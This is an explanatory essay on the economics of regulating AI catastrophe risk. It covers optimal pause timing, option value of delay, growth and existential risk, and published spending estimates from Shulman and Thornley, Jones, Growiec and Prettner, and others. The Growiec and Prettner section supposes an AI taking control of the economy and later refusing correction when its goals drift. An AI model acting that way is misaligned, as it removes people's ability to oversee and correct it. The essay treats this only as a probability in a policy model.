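The 97% figure counts a year of life a thousand years from now the same as a year of life next year. If an agency discounted years of life at the official US rates, the threshold would fall to about 44% at a 3% discount rate and 26% at 7%. These are still enormous risks, but they are less than half the original figure.

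Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the danger, since the choice is rarely between launching now and never launching. At a death rate of 1 in 40 a year, the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during an extra year's wait and so missing the launch. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the extra year is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 18%. For most settings, the best delay is a few years at most. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research progresses very fast, because the risk soon falls, and it is also not worthwhile if progress is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk.

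He thinks the best time to pause is after developers have a system capable enough to deploy. Researchers could then study the real system and use it to speed up their work, so he expects rapid safety gains at first and slower ones later. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years.

Deaths during a delay could dominate an official analysis too. About 3 million US residents die each year. Suppose the example rule delayed by one year a medical revolution that would have prevented nearly all of those deaths. At $10 million each, the lost lives would be worth about $30 trillion, and the break-even cut would be about 1 in 110. Even a 1% chance of such a delay would have an expected cost of $300 billion, as much as the delayed output, and would bring the break-even cut to about 1 in 4,900. But an agency would need evidence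 for that 1%, and Bostrom expects clinical trials to slow the arrival of new treatments.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has drawn strong objections. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant responded to the complaint that such an analysis should not guide public decisions. The participant noted that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they give little weight to future people or to foreigners. That fairly describes the official inputs to the example rule, but it does not make the narrow view right. Bostrom himself warns in the paper's introduction that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

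### What society can learn by waiting

Delay can also produce information. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can adopt a powerful new technology one sector at a time. The technology may have disastrous uses, and if a disaster occurs, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster lies ahead, in which case it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology at that point would be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is still to come, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The sectors with the least potential for harm should therefore adopt first and the most dangerous last. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one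 by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because the model assumes that the technology keeps improving whether or not a given sector uses it. A sector that waits a year therefore loses only that year's extra output, whereas an irreversible disaster causes damage every year from then on, and the damage grows with the technology's power. At the model's 4% discount rate, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount. If the damage grows by 3.8% a year, its present value is 500 times that amount.

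Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that vary by sector, or a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. For instance, if the dangers become clear mainly through use, society may learn more from a few early experiments than from waiting.

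The model fits disinformation or cyberattacks better than extinction, because after extinction nobody would be left to switch back to the old technology. A few years without a disaster provide little evidence about extinction risk, so developers and regulators would have to use the delay for testing.

Suppose an AI system would bring the US benefits worth $10 trillion. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case deploying it brings a 1% chance of extinction, an expected loss of $34 trillion. Waiting a year for tests costs 3% of the benefits. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the options compare as follows:

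| Decision | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | $6.6 trillion |
| Wait, with tests that detect every dangerous system | $8.7 trillion |
| Wait, with tests that detect half of dangerous systems | $7.5 trillion |
| Wait and learn nothing | $6.3 trillion |

The option value of delay is the gain from being able to decide later with better information. In this example, waiting is worthwhile if the tests would detect a dangerous system at least 12% of the time and someone is willing to cancel the launch. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he adds safety tests to his model. The best policy is then to launch early if systems keep passing the tests and later if they keep failing.

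### Whether slower growth is safer

A restriction on AI might not reduce the danger at all if it prolongs a dangerous period, an argument Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their basic model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the current level of technology, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction. The total risk is about 10% if this stage lasts 20 years, and about 5% if progress is twice as fast. If progress stops partway through, the danger continues, and the total risk over a century is 39%.

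The argument works only if a safer stage lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect one. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk could then rise and later fall, as pollution did in some countries that grew richer. In a newer version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

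This result concerns faster progress in all technologies together, so it is not a general argument against AI rules. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. A rule that slows development of the most capable AI models but leaves safety research alone is similarly selective. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even several years of such selective progress could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

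Another limit is that some dangers come from taking a new step, however fast it is taken. If switching on the first superintelligent system carries a 5% risk, doing it a year earlier doesn't shorten any dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth has an ambiguous effect on this kind of risk. Loss of control over AI looks more like a risk of this kind, while misuse of existing AI systems looks more like one that continues throughout a dangerous period.

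### Dangers that a restriction can create

The most direct countervailing risk is that development moves to less careful actors. Suppose the example rule costs $400 billion and cuts extinction risk from the developers it covers by 1 in 5,000, a benefit worth $680 billion. The rule passes easily if nothing else changes. But if work moves abroad and adds 1 in 10,000 to extinction risk, the net safety benefit falls to $340 billion and the rule fails.

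Careful developers may also predict their rivals' actions poorly. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more. Sharing safety techniques with selfish actors might not reduce the total risk, because they could respond by deploying sooner.

Restrictions can also remove defenses. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal attack it. If a rule delays the model for everyone who obeys the law, criminals have longer to exploit the flaws with older tools. Giving selected defenders access would avoid some of this loss, but the regulator would have to decide who qualifies.

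Concentration of power is harder to put a price on. A licensing system can protect the largest companies from competitors that can't afford to comply. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, with less openness and democratic oversight. He also warns that enforcing a long pause might require a powerful system of control, and describes a scenario in which chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends.

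Bostrom's list gives no probabilities for these possibilities. An agency following the 2003 circular should require evidence of the same quality for the claim that work will move abroad as for the claim that a safeguard prevents extinction. It should also count the ways a rule could reduce such risks. Slowing the leading companies might reduce the pressure on their rivals to cut corners, and an unregulated company might concentrate power more effectively than a regulator could. Looking only at the worst case doesn't settle whether to regulate, because both action and inaction can end badly.

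The design of a rule can reduce several of these dangers. A rule that applies to every model sold in the United States gives developers less reason to move abroad than one that applies only to models trained there. A fixed end date makes a temporary pause less likely to become permanent, although it also lets developers wait for the pause to expire.

### The September 2026 proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. A cost-benefit analysis should treat these proposals separately because they differ in how much they delay development and in what risks they create.

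The table uses invented figures for each. It assumes that a slowdown postpones AI's benefits by six months, at $300 billion a year, and that if only US companies slow down, less careful rivals add 1 in 50,000 to the risk of extinction:

| Proposal | Direct cost | Delayed benefits | Created risk | Total | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | $2 billion | None | None | $2 billion | 1 in 1.7 million |
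| Slowdown by US companies | $10 billion | $150 billion | $68 billion | $228 billion | About 1 in 15,000 |
| International slowdown | $20 billion | $150 billion | None | $170 billion | 1 in 20,000 |

The international slowdown has twice the direct cost of the American one, but its threshold is easier to meet because rivals slow down too. That advantage depends on compliance. If there is a one-in-four chance that another country cheats and adds the same 1 in 50,000 risk, the expected cost rises by $17 billion and the threshold rises to about 1 in 18,000, which is still easier to meet than the threshold for slowing US companies alone. If cheating were certain, the agreement would be worse than the American slowdown, because it would create the same risk at a higher direct cost.

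Competing companies that agree on how fast to improve their products could also use the agreement to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Government supervision would reduce that danger but would give officials more control over the industry.

A pause may also come too early. On Bostrom's assumptions, a six-month pause is worth more once a system is ready to deploy than in the years before, and a pause that seems pointless can make people less willing to accept a later one. Supporters of an earlier slowdown can answer that people may not recognize the right moment when it comes, or that rivalry may by then be too intense for anyone to stop.

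Evaluators could help with that problem because they cause little delay and their findings could show whether a particular system justifies a slowdown. If they have a 5% chance of finding a danger that would give a slowdown a net benefit of $500 billion, and companies would act on the finding, that chance alone makes the evaluators worth $25 billion, more than twelve times their assumed cost.

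## Published estimates of how much to spend on AI catastrophe

Published estimates of what preventing an AI catastrophe is worth vary widely. The most conservative supports spending about $40 billion a year on a package that also covers pandemics and nuclear war. The highest would justify giving up most of people's consumption every year, or not building the most powerful AI at all.

### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme

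In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify more spending if it gave no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since at least five in nine people would die, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

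Ord's 10% estimate for AI is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which can include a permanent loss of human control that leaves people alive. Treating the full 10% as mass death somewhat overstates the risk to life that his figure implies.

The programme would run for ten years, at these costs:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, at the level in President Biden's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
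| A network that monitors water and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance research | Up to $10 billion |
| More staff for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the cost up to $400 billion and assume that the programme cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Among 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's 2021 range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting for ten years at 7% reduces this to $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if only they are counted.

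Those inputs are deliberately conservative. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with the department's main value of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate.

The assumed cut in risk is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they rely on judgement, without a model or data. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about 5% of the total risk. The preferred figure of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter of it, which is a lot to expect from ten years of research, monitoring and diplomacy.

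The result also supports AI spending less directly than it seems to. AI accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate of total risk but only about 3% of the programme's cost. The programme would still pass the cost-benefit test if the AI research achieved nothing and the other measures delivered the whole 0.1-point reduction in risk.

On the same harsh inputs, $10 billion of AI research alone would break even if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000, or 0.15% of the AI risk in that decade. Many people would accept that figure for research, but it doesn't carry over to a rule that delays AI, which has costs that the research programme doesn't include.

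The case for the pandemic measures is much firmer because officials can check it against history, unlike the case for AI. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost.

### Their case against a longtermist budget

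Longtermists might want governments to go further. Under what Shulman and Thornley call a "strong longtermist policy", a government would give overwhelming moral weight to the loss of all future generations. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or keep trained survivors in sealed underground colonies. It would raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care and parks to fund these measures, and voters would remove it from office.

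They also claim that such a policy would gain little. A policy based on cost-benefit analysis would already fund the best ways to reduce existential risk, and further spending would have steeply diminishing returns because safety measures overlap.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second, so either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Once one is in place, adding the other would cut it by only 0.25 points.

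This argument is reasonable for a list of research projects and monitoring systems. It is weaker if the only way to make AI safe is very expensive, such as a long slowdown. Suppose a slowdown costs $10 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points. On the harsh inputs, the benefit to Americans is about $3.2 trillion, so the slowdown fails a cost-benefit test, but a strong longtermist would accept it. The cost-benefit and longtermist policies would then leave humanity facing quite different levels of risk. Shulman and Thornley give no numerical estimate of this difference.

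They advise longtermists to commit to the cost-benefit standard in politics rather than treat it as a first step toward larger demands, because other citizens would otherwise have reason to distrust them. They also warn against counting trillions of future lives and then comparing the resulting cost per life with an ordinary government threshold. If governments funded everything that passed this test, most citizens would find the bill unacceptable.

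### Altruistic willingness to pay

A government can still give future generations some weight if its present citizens want it to. Altruistic willingness to pay is the amount people would give up to uphold a moral commitment, such as protecting wilderness or helping people they will never meet. Shulman and Thornley want agencies to count it, following the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people suffer a real loss when the government ignores their moral commitments.

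Agencies have occasionally done something similar. When the Department of Justice required better access to public buildings for wheelchair users, it noted that the rule would pass a cost-benefit test if other people were willing to pay pennies each for that access. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected an Interior Department method for measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people place on the mere existence of unspoiled places.

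For existential risk, counting what people would pay to protect humanity's future would mainly help justify projects that hardly benefit anyone alive today. A stocked refuge, for example, might shelter a few thousand people who could rebuild after a disaster, but it would save too few present lives to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year toward humanity's recovery, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

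Concern for other people's safety and concern for what they pay for it can cancel out, but Shulman and Thornley point out that future generations will not pay for a refuge that the present generation builds. This is true if the government pays for the refuge with current taxes, but less so if it borrows.

Finding out what people would pay is harder. The five-dollar figure is an illustration, and people's answers to questions about extinction change a great deal when a survey prompts them to think about the long term. That helps longtermists, who hope to persuade people to pay more, but it leaves an agency without a stable number.

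### Jones's comparison with Covid-19

Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which killed about 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate he puts at around 0.3%. Americans stayed at home and businesses closed, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so he suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile. He concedes that nobody showed 4% was the right amount for Covid.

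He then builds a model in which people divide their income y between consumption c and safety spending x. Extinction may happen once, at the end of a period of T years, with a probability δ(x) that falls as spending rises. People choose x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption now, V is the utility of the rest of their lives if they survive, and β is a discount factor. The best choice satisfies

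u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the wellbeing people lose by spending one more dollar on safety. The right side is the future wellbeing they can expect to gain from it. If s is the share of income spent on safety, Jones rearranges this as

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × value of remaining life

The term η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A $10 million life is worth about 180 times average yearly consumption. With η at 0.01 and a 1% risk, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

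For a fuller answer, he needs to specify how spending reduces the danger:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀, and even unlimited spending can remove only a share φ of it. The constant α depends on ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, both φ and ξ are 0.5, and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending a year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second lowers it to 0.625%.

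Jones solves the model for the baseline and then changes one input at a time:

| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP | Remaining extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
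| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Because nobody knows the right inputs, he also runs 10 million Monte Carlo simulations. Each draws the initial risk from between 0% and 2%, φ from between 0 and 1, ξ from between 0 and 0.99, the value of life from between $5 million and $15 million, and the number of years from between 5 and 20. Every value in a range is equally likely. Two further sets of runs add a future generation or allow risks of up to 10%:

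| Set of runs | Average best spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP | Runs with no spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ranges | 8.1% of GDP | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| One future generation also counts | 18.4% of GDP | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Initial risk up to 10% | 20.7% of GDP | 86.5% | 12.8% |

In the baseline set, fewer than 2% of runs support a budget above zero but below 1% of GDP. Nearly all runs support either a very large programme or no spending, and those that support no spending combine a low risk with ineffective spending.

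The 65.1% depends on ranges that Jones chose, including the assumption that a φ of 0.9 is as likely as a φ of 0.1, so it is not the probability that the United States should spend 1% of GDP. The 8.1% is the average of the best budgets from 10 million runs. Someone who doesn't know which run is right has to pick one amount in advance, and the best amount to pick is generally different from that average.

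### Why Jones's baseline is too high

These results come from a March 2025 working paper. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the version published as a book chapter, keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases Jones considers.

A simple check casts doubt on the working paper's numbers. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In return, the chance of extinction falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones's own estimate of willingness to pay to remove the entire 1% risk is $100,000, which is less than the baseline budget costs to remove a third of that risk.

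The equations appear to mix up years and periods. They count all ten years of spending when working out how much risk the money removes, but only one year's worth when working out what people give up. Correcting this divides the value of life by ten relative to the cost, which has the same effect in the model as dividing the risk by ten. The best budgets for a ten-year period then become:

| Initial extinction risk | Working paper | With ten years of costs |
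|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | Nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | Nothing |
| 5% | Higher still | 8.3% of GDP |
| 10% | Higher still | 15.8% of GDP |

With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Most of the Monte Carlo runs with risks below 2% would also yield zero spending.

A huge budget is therefore justified only if the risk is much higher, or the spending much more effective, than Jones assumes. AI Impacts' survey medians of 5% to 10% are high enough, but those questions had no ten-year deadline and included outcomes other than extinction.

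A result of zero is also weak evidence about the value of small budgets. With US GDP at $30 trillion, the first $1 billion in Jones's formula cuts the risk by only about 1 in 8.7 million, and the hundredth billion cuts it by almost as much. But in a field that has received little money, the first billion would probably achieve far more than the hundredth.

### Growiec and Prettner's comparison of futures

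In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for very fast growth, and how much they should pay to avoid it. Jones's 2024 paper treated extinction as a danger that comes with using AI, while Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that appear long after AI has taken over the main economic decisions.

In their account, doom requires several things to go wrong. AI that can do every economically valuable task has to arrive (probability p₁) and take control (p₂). Its goals may then conflict with human survival from the start (p₃). If they don't, they may drift later, and the AI may refuse correction (p₄). The total is

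p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

For example, if p₁ is 80%, p₂ is 50%, and p₃ and p₄ are each 10%, the first path contributes 4% and the second 3.6%. Solving the initial problem completely would still leave a 4% risk from later drift.

They then compare total wellbeing in two worlds. In the world without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no extinction risk. In the world with one, consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year, but everyone may die at once. The largest acceptable risk depends on risk aversion, the same parameter that sets how quickly extra money loses its value in Jones's 2024 model.

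An earlier version of the paper treated 2 as the realistic value, and the revision uses 1.5. At a 3% discount rate, their formula gives the risks in the second column:

| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable extinction risk | Implied value of a year of life | Largest acceptable risk if subsistence is $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 years' consumption | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | About 430 years' consumption | 9% |
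| 2 | About 1 in 87,000 | About 47,000 years' consumption | 1.2% |

With risk aversion at 1.5 or 2, society should build the technology only if it is almost perfectly safe. If the danger keeps rising with consumption, society should never build it when risk aversion is 2.

The third column shows a serious weakness. Growiec and Prettner assign zero utility both to death and to consumption at subsistence level. Their published results are consistent with starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, as if consumption were measured in dollars and subsistence were $1 a year. With risk aversion at 2, people that far above subsistence already have 99.998% of the maximum utility, so almost no risk is worth taking.

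This puts the value of a year of life at about $2 billion when risk aversion is 2 and about $20 million when it is 1.5. Jones used about $250,000, in line with official practice. The last column instead sets subsistence at $1,000 a year, which raises the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 about a thousandfold, from 1 in 87,000 to 1.2%. That is still below many experts' estimates of the risk, so some reasonable inputs still favour not building the technology.

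Growiec and Prettner estimate willingness to pay using a risk aversion of 1, where this problem is smallest. Their formula implies that people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year forever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. For a 1% chance, it gives about 19%.

Those sacrifices are less extreme than they sound because they are made in an economy growing by 30% a year. At that rate, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it delays each standard of living by about seven years. If growth were slower, giving up the same share would mean a much longer delay.

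A more basic limit is that these prices are for removing the danger completely, which nobody is offering to do. The model also has no equation linking spending to risk reduction, so it can support the claim that society spends too little on AI safety only if useful ways to spend more exist.

### Who would pay, and what the money would buy

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly in AI safety but doubts that governments will spend as much as Jones recommends. Jones's model has one representative person and no countries. In the pandemic, people who stayed at home protected themselves first, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens. Preventing extinction offers no such private advantage, which creates a free-rider problem. If the United States restricted its own developers, another country could also undo the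 benefit by taking more risks.

Chevalier uses asteroid defence as an example of what governments actually pay to reduce catastrophic risk. The United States began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless one. She estimates generously that this programme cost $3 billion and halved the risk. Over ten years, that lowers the chance of a strike fatal to the US by 1.2 in 100,000, which equals about 4,100 expected lives saved in a population of 340 million. The cost is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values the life of someone with 30 years left to live.

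The estimate counts a strike by a city-killing asteroid as if it killed the whole country. Leaving those strikes out raises the cost to about $1.2 million per life, still well below the standard value. A low cost per life doesn't prove that the government undervalues lives, because it could mean that NASA found a cheap way to save them. Chevalier interprets the low cost as underspending because she assumes that more money would have bought safety at the same rate, though she notes that the technology may not work that way.

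Her stronger evidence is political. In a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults said asteroid monitoring should be a top priority for NASA, yet the budget for it stayed small. Europe spent about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spent almost nothing. AI safety will probably be harder to fund, because the danger is more disputed and restrictions can cost countries money immediately.

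Even a willing government might struggle to spend the money well. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. At an assumed $500,000 per researcher, $300 billion would pay for 600,000 researchers. Some of the money could go to computing power and secure facilities, but training that many capable people would take years.

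Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, responds to Jones's paper in slides titled *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* He notes that total AI investment was then only about 1% of US GDP, so the safety budget would have matched it. He also questions whether safety spending is separate from AI development, because most proposed safeguards affect how companies build their systems.

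If "spending" includes output lost by slowing AI down, a country could reach 1% of GDP without hiring anyone. That would be closer to the pandemic, when most of the 4% was lost economic activity rather than government spending. But it would also change Jones's question from one about buying safety to one about how much growth to give up.

A government might also save lives more cheaply elsewhere. Health researchers often judge treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (a year in full health). Shulman and Thornley calculate that if each such year is valued at $100,000, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in catastrophic risk is worth $412 billion, barely more than their programme costs. At $50,000, a threshold that US analysts often cite, the same cut is worth $206 billion, which is less than the cost. The programme would still pass at that threshold if it cut the risk by 0.5 points.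 Shulman and Thornley think the $50,000 figure is outdated and has no good justification. Still, a health official who must reject treatments that exceed it could fairly ask why catastrophe prevention gets a more generous threshold.

### Where the estimates disagree

The studies ask different questions, so their headline figures are not directly comparable:

| Study | Danger | What the spending achieves | Result | Weakest assumption |
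|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley | 1.85% chance in ten years that AI, a pandemic or nuclear war kills at least 5 billion | $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 to 0.5 points | Benefits of 1.6 to over 20 times the cost | The cut in risk |
| Jones | 1% chance of extinction from AI in ten years | A year's GDP cuts the risk by 0.25 points | 15.8% of GDP a year, or nothing if the model counts all ten years of costs | How effective spending is |
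| Growiec and Prettner | A 10% chance of extinction at AI takeover, among other cases | Removes the whole risk | 87.5% of consumption every year, or no AI | Subsistence at $1 a year |
| Chevalier | Asteroid strikes | $3 billion halves the risk | Actual spending implies about $0.75 million per life | More money buys safety at the same rate |

The first two estimates differ largely because they assume spending reduces the risk by different amounts. In the harsh version of Shulman and Thornley's calculation, $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 400,000. Under Jones's formula, the first $1 billion cuts it by 1 in 8.7 million, about a twentieth as much. The size of the risk explains little of the difference, since Shulman and Thornley's total risk is less than twice Jones's. Both use official values of life.

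Whether the example rule passes depends on which rate is used. If its $100 billion reduced extinction risk at Shulman and Thornley's rate, the reduction would be 1 in 4,000 and the rule would easily pass. At Jones's rate, the reduction would be about 1 in 87,000, well short of the 1 in 34,000 the rule needs. Shulman and Thornley's rate comes from a programme mostly about pandemics, and Jones's comes from a guess about what a year's GDP could achieve, so neither is an estimate of what a particular AI safeguard would do.

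## Fat-tailed losses and several catastrophes at once

Most published estimates of the value of preventing an AI catastrophe assume a single event of a fixed size, such as human extinction. AI could also cause many smaller disasters, and the average loss then depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get larger. Governments also face pandemics, nuclear war and climate change at the same time, and preventing one disaster changes how much it is worth paying to prevent another.

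### Thin and fat tails

In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme losses are likely enough to dominate the average, whereas in a thin-tailed one their probability falls so quickly with size that they barely affect it.

Suppose two analysts forecast the yearly damage from AI in the United States and agree on every loss up to $20 billion. Beyond that point, the first thinks each extra $10 billion of damage is ten times less likely. The second thinks damage has to become a hundred times larger before its chance falls by a factor of ten:

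| Yearly damage of at least | Chance with a thin tail | Chance with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | 10% |
| $20 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $40 billion | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| $2 trillion | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| $200 trillion | Practically zero | 0.01% |
| $3,400 trillion (every resident dies) | Practically zero | 0.0024% |

If $3,400 trillion is the largest possible loss, the expected damage is $4.3 billion a year with the thin tail and $169 billion with the fat one. About half of the $169 billion comes from the 1-in-41,000 chance that everyone dies. Past records would rarely show which analyst is right, because there is a 60% chance of going 50 years without a loss above $20 billion.

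The fat-tailed average also depends on the largest loss the analyst counts. Capping losses at $2 trillion gives $7.9 billion a year, and capping them at $200 trillion gives $44 billion.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, compares this problem to writing a building code for earthquakes. Planners might first consider only earthquakes that happen at least once a century and ban building within 100 meters of a fault. If including rarer earthquakes barely changes that distance, they can stop there. But there is no best rule if the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 meters, as they include rarer and rarer earthquakes.

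### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that some dangers have this property. He called his result the dismal theorem. It has four steps:

1. Let y be the logarithm of future consumption, measured relative to today's. If y follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the analyst knows its spread, the tail is thin.
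2. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the spread from limited data and allow for the chance that it is larger than the data suggest. This turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a normal one.
3. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people. Its value is e^(−γy), where γ is risk aversion. With γ at 2, cutting consumption to a tenth makes an extra unit worth 100 times as much, and this value has no upper limit as consumption nears zero.
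4. Expected value multiplies each outcome's probability by the value of an extra unit. Compare y = −10, where consumption is 1/22,000 of today's, with y = −20. With enough data for ten degrees of freedom, the second outcome is roughly 2,000 times less likely, but an extra unit is worth 485 million times as much. The products keep growing, so their sum is infinite.

People today should therefore give up any amount of consumption to guarantee one extra unit in the future. With a normal distribution of known spread, the probabilities fall fast enough to keep the sum finite.

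Weitzman did not propose unlimited spending. He put a floor under consumption, at the level where people die, and linked it to the value of survival. Let λ be that value, as a multiple of yearly consumption. With γ at 2, his equations imply that the largest share of consumption people would give up to remove a probability p of catastrophe is

share = pλ ÷ (1 + pλ)

He suggests a λ of about 100 for an individual life and presumably much more for civilization. With a λ of 1,000, people would give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% risk.

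### The replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

Nordhaus objects that the theorem holds only if the harm from falling consumption has no limit. Under Weitzman's original assumptions, for example, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely the impact is, even if the probability is 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive.

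He also points out that the sum becomes infinite only if the tail is fat enough relative to people's risk aversion. To test this, he examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He concluded that the sum would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, a level he considered higher than economists normally observe.

That conclusion looks too strong. Nordhaus estimated how fast the chance of a fall of at least a given size declines as the size increases, but his formula needs the rate for a fall of exactly that size. Correcting this lowers the required risk aversion from 4 to 3, and his estimate for the worst collapses implies only about 2.4. His data also come from countries that survived, often with help from abroad, so they provide little evidence about a worldwide AI disaster.

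For climate change, Nordhaus offers another way to limit the tail. He uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C, but no comparable record exists for AI.

His most useful objection for regulators is that the theorem doesn't consider what a policy would do to the risk. If no defense could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would do is no reason to buy a defense. Similarly, a cost-benefit analysis should credit an AI rule only for the part of the tail it removes.

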